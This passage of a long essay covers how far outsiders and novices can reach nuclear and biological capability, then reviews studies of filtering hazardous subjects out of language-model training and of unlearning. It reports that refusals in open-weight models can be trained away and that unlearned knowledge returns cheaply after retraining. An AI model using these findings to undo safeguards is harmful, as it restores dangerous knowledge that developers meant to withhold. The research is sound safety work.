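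Coster-Mullen worked as a historian or an archaeologist would. The Nuclear Museum describes more than 25 years of interviews with Manhattan Project scientists, mechanics and engineers, requests for government documents, and his own calculations. He spent hours comparing declassified photographs with written descriptions until he had a consistent account. He once threaded a small camera through a bomb casing on display in a museum. Wellerstein (2021), *In Memoriam*, is an obituary by a friend who had exchanged documents with him for about fifteen years. It calls him a "secret seeker", like Morland and Hansen. Morland wanted to discredit secrecy, but Coster-Mullen seemed to Wellerstein to be motivated mainly by affection for the subject and the people, and by a wish to prove himself as a researcher.

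Coster-Mullen told the radio reporter that nobody had leaked anything to him and that he had found everything "hiding in plain sight". Wellerstein, however, writes that a veteran of the project "leaked" Coster-Mullen the main idea behind his most important finding, and that it agreed with other evidence he already had. Both men may be right, since Coster-Mullen may not have thought of an old man's hint about a 1945 bomb as a leak. Wellerstein's version matters more for judging what outsiders can do, because it means that the best of the amateurs, with decades of work and a very large archive, still needed a hint from someone who had worked on the project.

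Wellerstein at first treated the finding as a "maybe", like much else that circulates about nuclear weapons. Several years later he came across a wartime document, written for a different purpose, that made sense only if Coster-Mullen was right. There is no better test of a theory assembled from public traces, because the document's writer could not have influenced the theory and had no reason to support it.

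The reporter, Geoff Brumfiel, contacted several former weapons designers, but none would comment publicly on the book's accuracy, so the endorsements again came from outsiders. Wellerstein called the work the "gold standard". The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis said that if a truck driver could roughly replicate a bomb, there was "nothing mysterious about them". His remark fairly describes how much information the government and its veterans have let out, but it doesn't show how hard the bombs were to invent, because Coster-Mullen was copying a solution that other people had found.

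### When outsiders got it wrong

Coster-Mullen's finding overturned something that nearly everyone outside the government had believed for decades. History News Network, in an extract from the *New Yorker* profile, mentions dozens of historians who had tried to establish how the two bombs worked. They agreed on this point and were wrong, and the people who knew better could not say so. The historians' agreement must have looked like confirmation, but writers who rely on the same few sources, and on each other, will repeat the same mistake.

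Official silence has let other errors stand in the same way. When the Soviet Union tested a device in August 1953, American newspapers reported that it had a hydrogen bomb. The device was a different kind of weapon, but the American scientists who knew this could not correct the story without revealing secrets. In his letter to Percy, Hansen accused several government scientists of leaking. He was wrong about at least one of them, Edward Teller, who was not the source of the information Hansen attributed to him. Hansen's design was also not as good as Morland's.

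Morland had to print a correction a month after his article appeared. The government had confirmed that his account was broadly right without telling him which details were wrong, and he learned of the errors only through the lawsuit.

Mistakes in derivation tend to be found sooner. Warren describes a team of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equations for a chain reaction. Other physicists took about a year to notice, which Warren saw as a sign of how easily even experts miss a basic idea. But they were able to check the equations. Nobody could check the published accounts of the Hiroshima bomb in that way, and the error in them lasted for decades.

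## What a paper design leaves out: expert reviews, national programmes and unwritten skill

Weapons designers could have corrected many of the outsiders' mistakes, but the law kept most of them quiet. In 1977, however, several of them gave Congress a public judgment on what people without access to secrets could achieve. It appeared in *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that gave Congress technical advice. Senators Abraham Ribicoff, John Glenn and Charles Percy had asked for the study to examine how nuclear weapons might spread.

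### What the designers told Congress

J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos chaired the study's task force on nuclear weapons. Its members included a specialist from Sandia and a Harvard chemist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Two other members had a personal stake in the question. Theodore Taylor was helping to judge his own warnings, which had inspired the student designs. Robert Selden was one of the three Livermore physicists and knew first-hand how much work their design had taken.

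They treated governments and small groups as separate cases. They concluded that many nations could design and build nuclear explosives with predictable and reliable yields, even without a nuclear test. A government would need more than a dozen well-trained and very competent people with experience in several fields of science and engineering, a place to run field tests, and a modest scientific establishment already in place. A well-run programme might take about two years and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, not counting the time and money needed to get fissile material.

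A dozen people working for two years is at least 24 person-years, about eight times the Livermore physicists' total. Most of the gap is probably because making a weapon takes more work than designing one, though the Livermore figure also leaves out the laboratory's help. The Office of Technology Assessment thought success would depend more on the particular people's strengths and weaknesses than on the country's technological base.

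The study's confidence about testing is harder to reconcile with Wellerstein's view that designers learn to trust a weapon only by correcting their equations against real explosions. They disagree partly because the study assumed an experienced team that could build and test parts, whereas Wellerstein was writing about three newcomers working on paper. But the task force could not publish the classified experience behind its judgment, so readers had to take its word.

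The study was more cautious about small groups. It said that a few people who had never seen classified literature "could possibly" design and build a crude device if they had the material and a fraction of a million dollars. They would need at least one person who could search and understand the technical literature in several fields, and a technician with a wide range of practical skills. They would probably be unable to predict the yield accurately. The device might fail completely because of faulty design or construction, and a careless or incompetent member might be seriously injured or killed. Even so, the study called it "a clear possibility" that a clever and competent group would succeed.

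None of the paper exercises had tested the requirement for a technician. Phillips and the Livermore physicists all had the qualities of the literature searcher. A reviewer might catch a faulty design on paper, but faulty construction and fatal accidents happen only when people build something.

Newspapers dropped much of this caution. In April 1977, before the published edition came out, NZPA-Reuter's *Report points to threat of nuclear-plant raids* said that a few terrorists could build "a successful, but crude, atomic bomb". The agency quoted the warning about total failure further down, but it also wrote that the device might be as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The published finding on small groups refers only to a "significant" yield that the group could not predict.

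*The Non-State Adversary*, the study's chapter on terrorists, also questioned whether they would want such a weapon. In the previous fifty years no single terrorist incident had killed more than 150 people, though terrorists could have killed many more with ordinary explosives. The chapter's explanation was that mass murder might alienate supporters, provoke a crackdown and split the group. It added that past restraint was no guarantee, and that a desperate group might decide differently. The worst case therefore requires people who are both competent enough to build the device and willing to use it, which is an unusual combination.

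Mark and Taylor also co-wrote *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper published ten years later on the same question, so the two documents are not fully independent sources.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The technician in the 1977 study has what sociologists call tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the usual distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it through practice and from each other.

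The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, says Polanyi was worried about governments that wanted to plan science. If part of a scientist's knowledge was too personal for anyone else to possess, no state could take it over. He summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". Later historians dropped the politics and used the idea to explain why techniques spread so slowly. In the 1930s, for example, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on their cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody who had worked on the original. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the period, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

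Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi, applied this to the bomb. In the abstract of *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that skill "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams" is crucial to nuclear weapons as well. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill would die with them, and nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in what MacKenzie and Spinardi call an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention again, even if it still had all the physics textbooks.

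MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) summarised their evidence for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Their first piece of evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project badly misjudged the work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many doing engineering that the physicists had not foreseen.

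In their interviews, designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were emphatic that computer programs did not remove the need for human judgment, even though by the 1990s the laboratories simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines. Between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests were meant to check the programs rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often happy if a result came within 25 percent of the prediction. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as they retired. Dennis, drawing on the same research and on work by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer.

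These figures make the Livermore critique less damning. Eby and Germain faulted the three beginners for trusting their predicted yield too much, but at the time even professionals with experience of real tests still considered a sizeable error normal.

However, the laboratories were shrinking after the Cold War, and designers who said that nobody could replace them were also defending their jobs. The sociologists had a cause too, since they argued for nuclear disarmament in their newspaper article. The interviews also concern demanding work, the fine adjustment of advanced weapons that a military will store for decades. A beginner who only wants a crude device might need much less judgment, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this. They write that nothing in their research rules out that people prepared to take short cuts could put such a device together reasonably quickly, and they think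 that South Africa did so to some extent.

Frank's remark to officials that understanding is much harder to pass on than blueprints seems to belong to the same argument. The National Security Archive takes him to have meant skills that people build up through practice and by defending their proposals in front of senior colleagues, which may be more than he said. Understanding is different from skill, and a blueprint can lack both. Somebody with the right training can rebuild an understanding of a weapon from books and calculations, which is roughly what Livermore thought its three physicists had done, but nobody can learn manual skill by reading. The experiment is therefore evidence only that the understanding Frank had in mind can be recovered without a teacher.

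### How long later programmes took

If building nuclear weapons depends on unwritten skill, countries that had a written design should still have struggled to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi think they did. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet scientists, who were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, took longer than the original project, and produced one that differed significantly from the original.

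The British case is awkward for the theory that skill travels in people. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb in person, and Fuchs himself went to work for Britain after the war, so the British had the people as well as the explicit knowledge. They should have been faster than the Soviet team, which had only documents, but they tested three years later. More likely, Britain was slower because Stalin gave the Soviet project far more of his country's resources and the American law of 1946 cut Britain off from further help, neither of which has much to do with skill.

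The Soviet delay is also hard to interpret, because the country was building an entire industry for making fissile material at the same time. Let *M* be the time needed to produce the material, *D* the time needed to design the weapon and prepare everything else, and *F* the time for the final work that cannot begin until the material arrives. If the first two go on side by side, the whole programme takes

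*T* = max(*M*, *D*) + *F*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the material takes six years, the design two and the final work half a year, for a total of six and a half years. If poor skills double the design time to four years, the total does not change, and a historian who looks only at the dates will see no effect. But if the same team has stolen material, so that *M* is zero, the longer design time raises the total from two and a half years to four and a half, and lack of skill becomes the main reason for the delay. Skill is also needed during *F*, whatever the source of the material. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that this last stage could be very short for a government that had prepared in secret, which might have explosives within days of seizing a plant that separates plutonium.

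National timetables are thus a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because slow programmes do not prove that it was missing and the success of several countries does not prove that it was unimportant. Better evidence would come from cases where a programme already had the material or the secrets.

Dennis gives an example from inside the United States. Livermore, the laboratory that later set the Nth Country Experiment, opened in 1952. Its beginners had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, and their first two tests failed. One explosion did not knock over the tower that held the device. But they were trying to build something very different from the Los Alamos weapons, using new materials and techniques, so their failures may show only that new designs often go wrong the first time.

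Pakistan would be a stronger case if the facts were better established. According to press reports that Dennis treats with caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough fissile material for two bombs in 1982. If the reports are right, *M* was then close to zero and much of *D* was done. Dennis writes that the gift seems to have had minimal effect on how fast Pakistan developed its own bomb, because its scientists still had to learn how to build one. He does not give the dates needed to check this, and a government may have its own reasons for not hurrying.

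Libya reportedly went further and tried to buy a complete weapons programme from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Iraq is often cited alongside these cases, but it is weak evidence about design. By its defeat in 1991 it had bought much equipment and still had not solved its design problems, but it had not made enough material for a single bomb either.

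Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He calls this a "show slower". The delay is valuable to intelligence agencies because it gives diplomats time to act.

### Sweden's unfinished programme

Of the national programmes, Sweden's came closest to a paper exercise, because it stopped after the design work. In *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), the Swedish historian Thomas Jonter draws on the archives of FOA, the country's defence research agency, to describe five large technical studies between 1948 and 1965, each of which advanced Swedish knowledge. The military had asked for the first report within weeks of Hiroshima. From 1949 a state-controlled company planned the country's civilian reactors so that they could also supply a weapons programme if parliament ever wanted one.

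In 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could make a nuclear weapon if it had the plutonium. Jonter dates the country's latent capability, meaning its ability to begin concrete preparations, to that year. The standard work had put it in 1957, a date taken from a dissertation that relied on open sources. An outsider working from published material had therefore dated the capability two years too late.

FOA's scientists planned for a hundred weapons, but the politicians never gave them a decision. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, had studied some physics at university and followed the research closely. In 1956 his Social Democratic party was divided, and he persuaded its board to wait. One of his reasons was that the government did not yet know enough about the technical requirements, although FOA had reported the year before that a weapon was feasible. In 1958 parliament allowed only "protection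 research", meaning research on how to defend the country against nuclear attack. Jonter (2019) writes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* that, in practice, FOA went on studying weapons design and production costs, with protection research as a cover. Anders Fröman, the former FOA scientist who helped Jonter get the documents declassified, disagreed with this part of his analysis.

When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, it had in principle assembled what it needed. However, its production chain still lacked a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel and a secure supply of a material that its reactors required. It also had to adapt its aircraft to carry the bombs. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, estimates that the country could by then have produced weapons within a few years.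 In 1961, American analysts had estimated that it would take three to four years after a decision to build them. Seven more years of research had not obviously brought a Swedish bomb closer, presumably because the remaining work was building plants.

This is good evidence for the view that fissile material explains most delays. Sweden had a feasible design on paper thirteen years before it ended its programme, and it still couldn't produce material in quantity. It also stopped for political reasons. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, the air force wanted to protect funding for an expensive new fighter, and the United States cut the price of reactor fuel for buyers who promised not to use it for weapons.

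The Swedish case, though, offers almost no evidence about unwritten skill. FOA judged its own work, as Livermore did, and no Swedish workshop ever had to build the design. FOA's confidence in 1955 may have been justified, or it may have been misplaced, like Wigner's before Los Alamos opened.

Sweden might also have been a test of the idea of uninvention, since its scientists gave up the work more than half a century ago. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate paid for the history to show international inspectors that the programme was over, and a follow-up, SKI's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (2002), had the same purpose. Some of the documents remain secret because of the treaty. Sweden's written knowledge has therefore outlived the programme, but nobody seems to have asked how much of its unwritten knowledge has. Ritchie (2023) has since widened the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear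 Disarmament*. He thinks lasting disarmament would mean unmaking a whole system of materials, institutions and habits of thought, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of it.

### Skill that moves into equipment

One objection to the uninvention argument is that the skill a task requires changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When laboratories first used it, each depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train people to operate. Cyclotrons have also become easier to use, and a company can now order a particle accelerator for its factory without hiring anyone from Berkeley, where the cyclotron was invented.

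Skill can also come from neighbouring fields. Dennis notes that nearly every technically minded young man in America between the wars had built his own radio. The physicists of the Manhattan Project therefore arrived knowing how to solder and find faults in a circuit, though nobody had trained them for weapons work. A country without a single weapons designer may likewise have many people who can do most of what a programme needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept some of this, noting that recent nuclear states could buy key equipment that earlier ones had to make. But they argue, citing Iraq, that buyers still need time to learn how to use it.

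The skill that remains after these concessions is so specific to weapons that no other industry uses it. It is real, and the interviews with designers describe it well. But neither side has measured how much of it there is, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment in which novices with good instructions tried to build a bomb. Biologists can run a similar experiment with harmless materials.

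### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model would help novices do practical laboratory work that could in principle be misused. In the summer of 2025 the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

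The experimenters assigned participants to two groups at random. The 76 people in one group had the ordinary internet, with every AI tool blocked. The 77 in the other had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but nobody taught them any technique for the tasks. For each task they got an objective and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

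The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). With so few successes, this difference is far too small to interpret, and the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate to a quarter to their multiplying it by 2.6.

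| Measure | Language model and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The trial is less conclusive than its size suggests, as the last two rows show. Everybody had expected far more people to finish, and because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the low numbers. It suggests that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further before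 they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the experimenters tracked. Those who succeeded at cell culture did so about six days sooner.

For the argument about unwritten skill, the poor results in both groups matter more than the difference between them. All 153 participants could read more or less everything on the open internet about these procedures, and they worked in a laboratory that others had equipped. Only nine of them, about 6 percent, completed the central tasks. The gap between having information and being able to use it was large, at least for beginners with eight weeks.

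The results for single tasks suggest that tacit knowledge does not explain the whole gap. Biologists usually learn to grow cells by working beside someone experienced, since the task depends on careful handling and on being able to see whether cells are healthy. The experimenters expected it to be difficult for that reason, but more than half of each group managed it. Many more failed at molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the right pieces and supplies, which is closer to a problem of information. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and the novices could not tell.

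Hong and colleagues suspect that this is a general weakness of novices, who, unlike experts, cannot recognise a bad answer and do not know what to ask next. The Livermore physicists had also struggled to know what to ask.

Some of the evidence does point to skills that are hard to convey in words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they learned by watching. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less. Between week two and week eight, participants with language models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

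*Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports similar views from working scientists. In interviews at twelve laboratories and field sites, researchers said they did not use the models for hands-on work partly because the models lack embodied, tacit knowledge. They also worried about mistakes in costly experiments and about using any device in cramped conditions. These are opinions about what a tool cannot do, and the cell culture result shows that specialists can overestimate how much a beginner needs a teacher.

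The trial has limits as evidence about nuclear weapons. The participants were mostly undergraduates, while a government would pick people like Dobson and Selden and give them years. The experimenters supplied the materials and the laboratory, which would be the hardest things to get in the nuclear case. Participants also worked on separate tasks without having to combine them into one project, so a real novice acting alone would probably succeed even less often.

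The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues point out that developers have since produced tools specially trained in biology that make fewer of the errors the novices ran into, and they warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. A better model might well close the part of the gap that came from wrong answers about DNA, but the trial cannot show how much of the gap would remain.

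## Filtering and unlearning: what happens when a subject is removed from a model

The novices in the biology trial used models trained on most of what is public. A developer worried about what people could learn from such a model can filter a subject out of the training text, which is the closest equivalent to withholding the classified literature. Researchers can then measure the model's knowledge of that subject.

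Researchers can train two models of the same design, with the same amount of training, one on all the text and the other on the text without the subject. Livermore could not make this comparison because it could not educate the same three physicists twice. If the two models differ by more than chance, the missing text is the reason.

### How Deep Ignorance chose what to leave out

Most later work in this area refers back to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, a collaboration between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It studies open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and retrain them. In a blog post of the same name, EleutherAI argues that teaching a model to refuse is plausible protection only where people use it through the developer's own monitored service. Someone with a private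 copy can train the refusals away. The researchers wanted to know whether teaching a model something it never knew is harder than removing its refusals.

They chose biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, and filtered in two stages. First, another language model listed typical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in. This stage cleared about 92 percent of the documents and took very little computing. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then separated the remaining documents that dealt with the subject from those that only shared its vocabulary, as a hospital leaflet might. The filtering used less than one percent of the computing needed for training.

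O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The stricter of their two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The milder filter did the same in the main phase, but in a short final phase with more specialised material, it used the classifier to review the flagged documents and kept about half of them.

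They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of their remaining text, so that every model had the same amount of training. To save money, they trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half of the questions on their main test, and their models are weaker than others of the same size.

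### A quiz in place of a weapon

That test, WMDP-Bio, is a public set of four-choice questions that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to test directly. It tests factual knowledge, such as which kind of virus suits a certain laboratory purpose. One of its six categories is also meant to cover tacit knowledge, which written questions can hardly test.

Scores on such a quiz are easy to misread. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and gets a share *g* of the others right by guessing. Its score is then

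*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*.

If a model guesses blindly among four options, *g*, the score from guessing, is 25 percent, and a score of 50 percent means the model knows a third of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio earns 46 percent. If *g* is 46 percent, a score of 50 percent means the model knows only about 7 percent.

They therefore made two harder versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The second showed the model no options and measured the probability it assigned to each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, which was still multiple-choice, they scored below the unfiltered model, though a model whose knowledge the researchers had disrupted after training scored even lower.

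The researchers tested whether filtering harmed performance in 53 school and university subjects outside biology, as well as in everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, and found no overall loss. Their claim covers abilities unrelated to biology, so it is less reassuring about ordinary biology that shares vocabulary with the removed subject.

O'Brien and colleagues thought that false information might protect a model better than ignorance, so they had another model rewrite the 24,453 documents with errors and trained on the results, but this often raised the quiz scores of filtered models. Incorrect biology cannot have taught the models correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the false documents made them familiar enough with the subject's language to guess better. If so, part of any rise in a quiz score after later training may also come from familiarity with the language.

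### Retraining on the missing subject

In their main experiment, the researchers retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Earlier protections of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

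This is not much in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text the models had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing if a suitable collection of text already existed.

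That condition may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and text collections cost over $200,000 to make, and expect that collecting good material on a truly dangerous subject would take a lot of money and expert help. They acknowledge that nobody understands well how a collection's effect on a model depends on the effort spent making it.

It is also unclear why the filtered models resisted relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) used the same Deep Ignorance models and found that the difference in relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered versions could disappear or reverse without any change in what either version knew. The missing information alone may therefore not explain the resistance. The experiments were short, and the paper limits its conclusion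 to those runs. This result does not affect the finding that the filtered models knew less to begin with.

Retraining also tests something different from the Livermore experiment. Giving a model the removed text and timing how long it takes to relearn the subject is like letting the three physicists into the classified library and counting the days until they caught up. Someone who retrains a model this way already has the literature. These experiments were not designed to test whether a model could derive the subject without that literature, from the science it kept.

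### Supplying the information in the question

A filtered model can also use information included in its prompt. To test this, the researchers had another model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract.

The result is narrower than it may sound, because the researchers had asked for questions that a layperson would find trivial if given the abstract. Passing the test shows that a model can find an answer in a paragraph, but not that it could combine twenty papers into a plan, which is closer to what the Livermore physicists did with their library.

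O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a model can look something up, its user usually can too, so the model adds little. This is less convincing when the user can find a paper but can't follow it, since people use models to explain difficult text. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own computers, because it could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for people it trusts.

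Circuit breaking, an unlearning method applied after training, did better than filtering here. It works on a model's internal signals, and models protected this way failed the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers therefore recommend combining the two methods, although none of their models withstood retraining and supplied text together.

### Filtering words instead of documents

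Deep Ignorance dropped whole documents, which wastes the unrelated text in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of a news story about growing vegetables without soil, which mentions in passing that the method reduces outbreaks of food poisoning. A filter that removes medical text by the document has to either keep the whole story, including the sentence on disease, or discard it all, including everything about vegetables and water use.

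The fragments matter because models can learn from them. In 2019 Radford and other researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents and found that it had learned basic French from scattered quoted phrases. Filtering by token removes such fragments and keeps the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford's models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked each medical token. The researchers either left the marked tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank. They varied the amount removed from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens and compared this method with removing whole documents. Among models that predicted medical text equally badly, those trained with token filtering predicted biology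 text better.

Their most striking figure is a 7,000-fold loss of computing efficiency on medicine. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how little computing an ordinary model would need to do equally well. If a developer spent 7,000 days of computer time training a model with medical tokens blanked out, it would predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained for one day. With whole-document filtering, where the loss was about 30-fold, it would match an ordinary model trained for 233 days. On subjects far from medicine, the filtered model would perform nearly as well as an ordinary model trained for the full 7,000 days.

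The number sounds larger than the difference in ability that it describes, because prediction improves slowly as computing increases. Researchers often describe the relation as

*L* = *c* / *C*^*a*,

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* the computing spent, and *c* and *a* are constants. If *a* were 0.1, an invented but not unreasonable value, a 7,000-fold loss of computing would make the error about 2.4 times as large, and a 30-fold loss would make it 1.4 times as large. The figure is also an estimate. The smallest of their models probably used about 900 times less computing than the largest, so a ratio of 7,000 seems to extend the trend beyond anything they trained.

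Their other tests still suggest that the filtered models lacked medical knowledge. The largest ones scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores fell slightly in biology and hardly changed in other sciences and the humanities. The models with token filtering also gave far fewer correct answers to open questions about health, and one of them wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

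A model has to recognise a subject to refuse questions about it, so Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could still learn to refuse. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The models filtered by blanking out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This works for one removed subject but not for distinctions within it, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

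### What comes back after unlearning

Unlearning lets developers avoid training a new model, and it looks successful at first, often more so than filtering. Rathi and Radford applied a common method, RMU, which pushes the model's internal signals on the chosen subject towards random noise. Before any retraining, the RMU models were worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones. When retraining began, their error fell steeply almost at once. At the largest model size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with an ordinary model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

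Quick recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because a model with a good grasp of biology might learn medicine fast. O'Brien and colleagues ran a better test by retraining their models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the removed biology. The models treated with circuit breaking could soon answer the questions again. The encyclopedia text can't have taught them the answers, so their parameters must have held the knowledge all along. The filtered models gained nothing from the same training. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that unlearning tends to hide knowledge, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

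A model's score just after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to what it has lost. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares many unlearned versions of four models before and after retraining. On three of the models, the versions made with the methods that looked best before retraining recovered the most accuracy afterward. In the most extreme case, two versions of one model had fallen to near-chance accuracy and regained 27 and 28 percentage points. Most of the versions that hardly changed under retraining were ones that unlearning had barely affected.

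Newer methods do better but don't solve the problem. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), a second stage of training after the unlearning reduced how much of the removed knowledge returned in later training, whether or not the later text dealt with the subject. The second stage slightly reduced general ability, and more of the knowledge still returned as the share of relevant text rose.

### Removing a subject while the model learns

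Late in 2026, Glarou and Jaggi combined the two approaches in *DETER*. They also used medicine as the proxy, filtered out the most strongly medical documents, and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The model thus had to build general abilities while getting worse at medicine.

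The table gives their results for the largest models. The first two columns of figures show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at recognising correct answers. The last column shows how much medical text each model then needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Added error, medical questions | Added error, biology questions | Medical text needed to catch up (million tokens) |
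|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

The unlearned model did worst on medicine at first, but it needed little more text to catch up than a model trained with filtering alone. With suppression during training, catching up took about twenty times as much text as with filtering alone. That was two million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text on which the model had trained.

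The biology column measures the damage to a neighbouring subject. Biology lost about a third as much as medicine under both kinds of filtering, and only about a seventh as much under suppression. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering damages biology less than document filtering does, but they compared the methods at an equal loss of medical knowledge. Here the token filter removed far more medical knowledge than the document filter, and a stricter document filter would presumably have done more damage to biology too.

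The column on catching up is hard to reconcile with Deep Ignorance, whose filtered models resisted relearning over 305 million tokens. Here a filtered model caught up after about 100,000. The models differ in size and the filters removed different subjects, but the larger reason is probably that the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted the text of medical papers, which depends partly on knowing how such papers usually read, and a model can learn that quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts, which a model has to learn one by one from the new text. Estimates of how durable a removal is can differ a thousandfold depending on what the researcher counts as recovery.

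### Bigger models and other subjects

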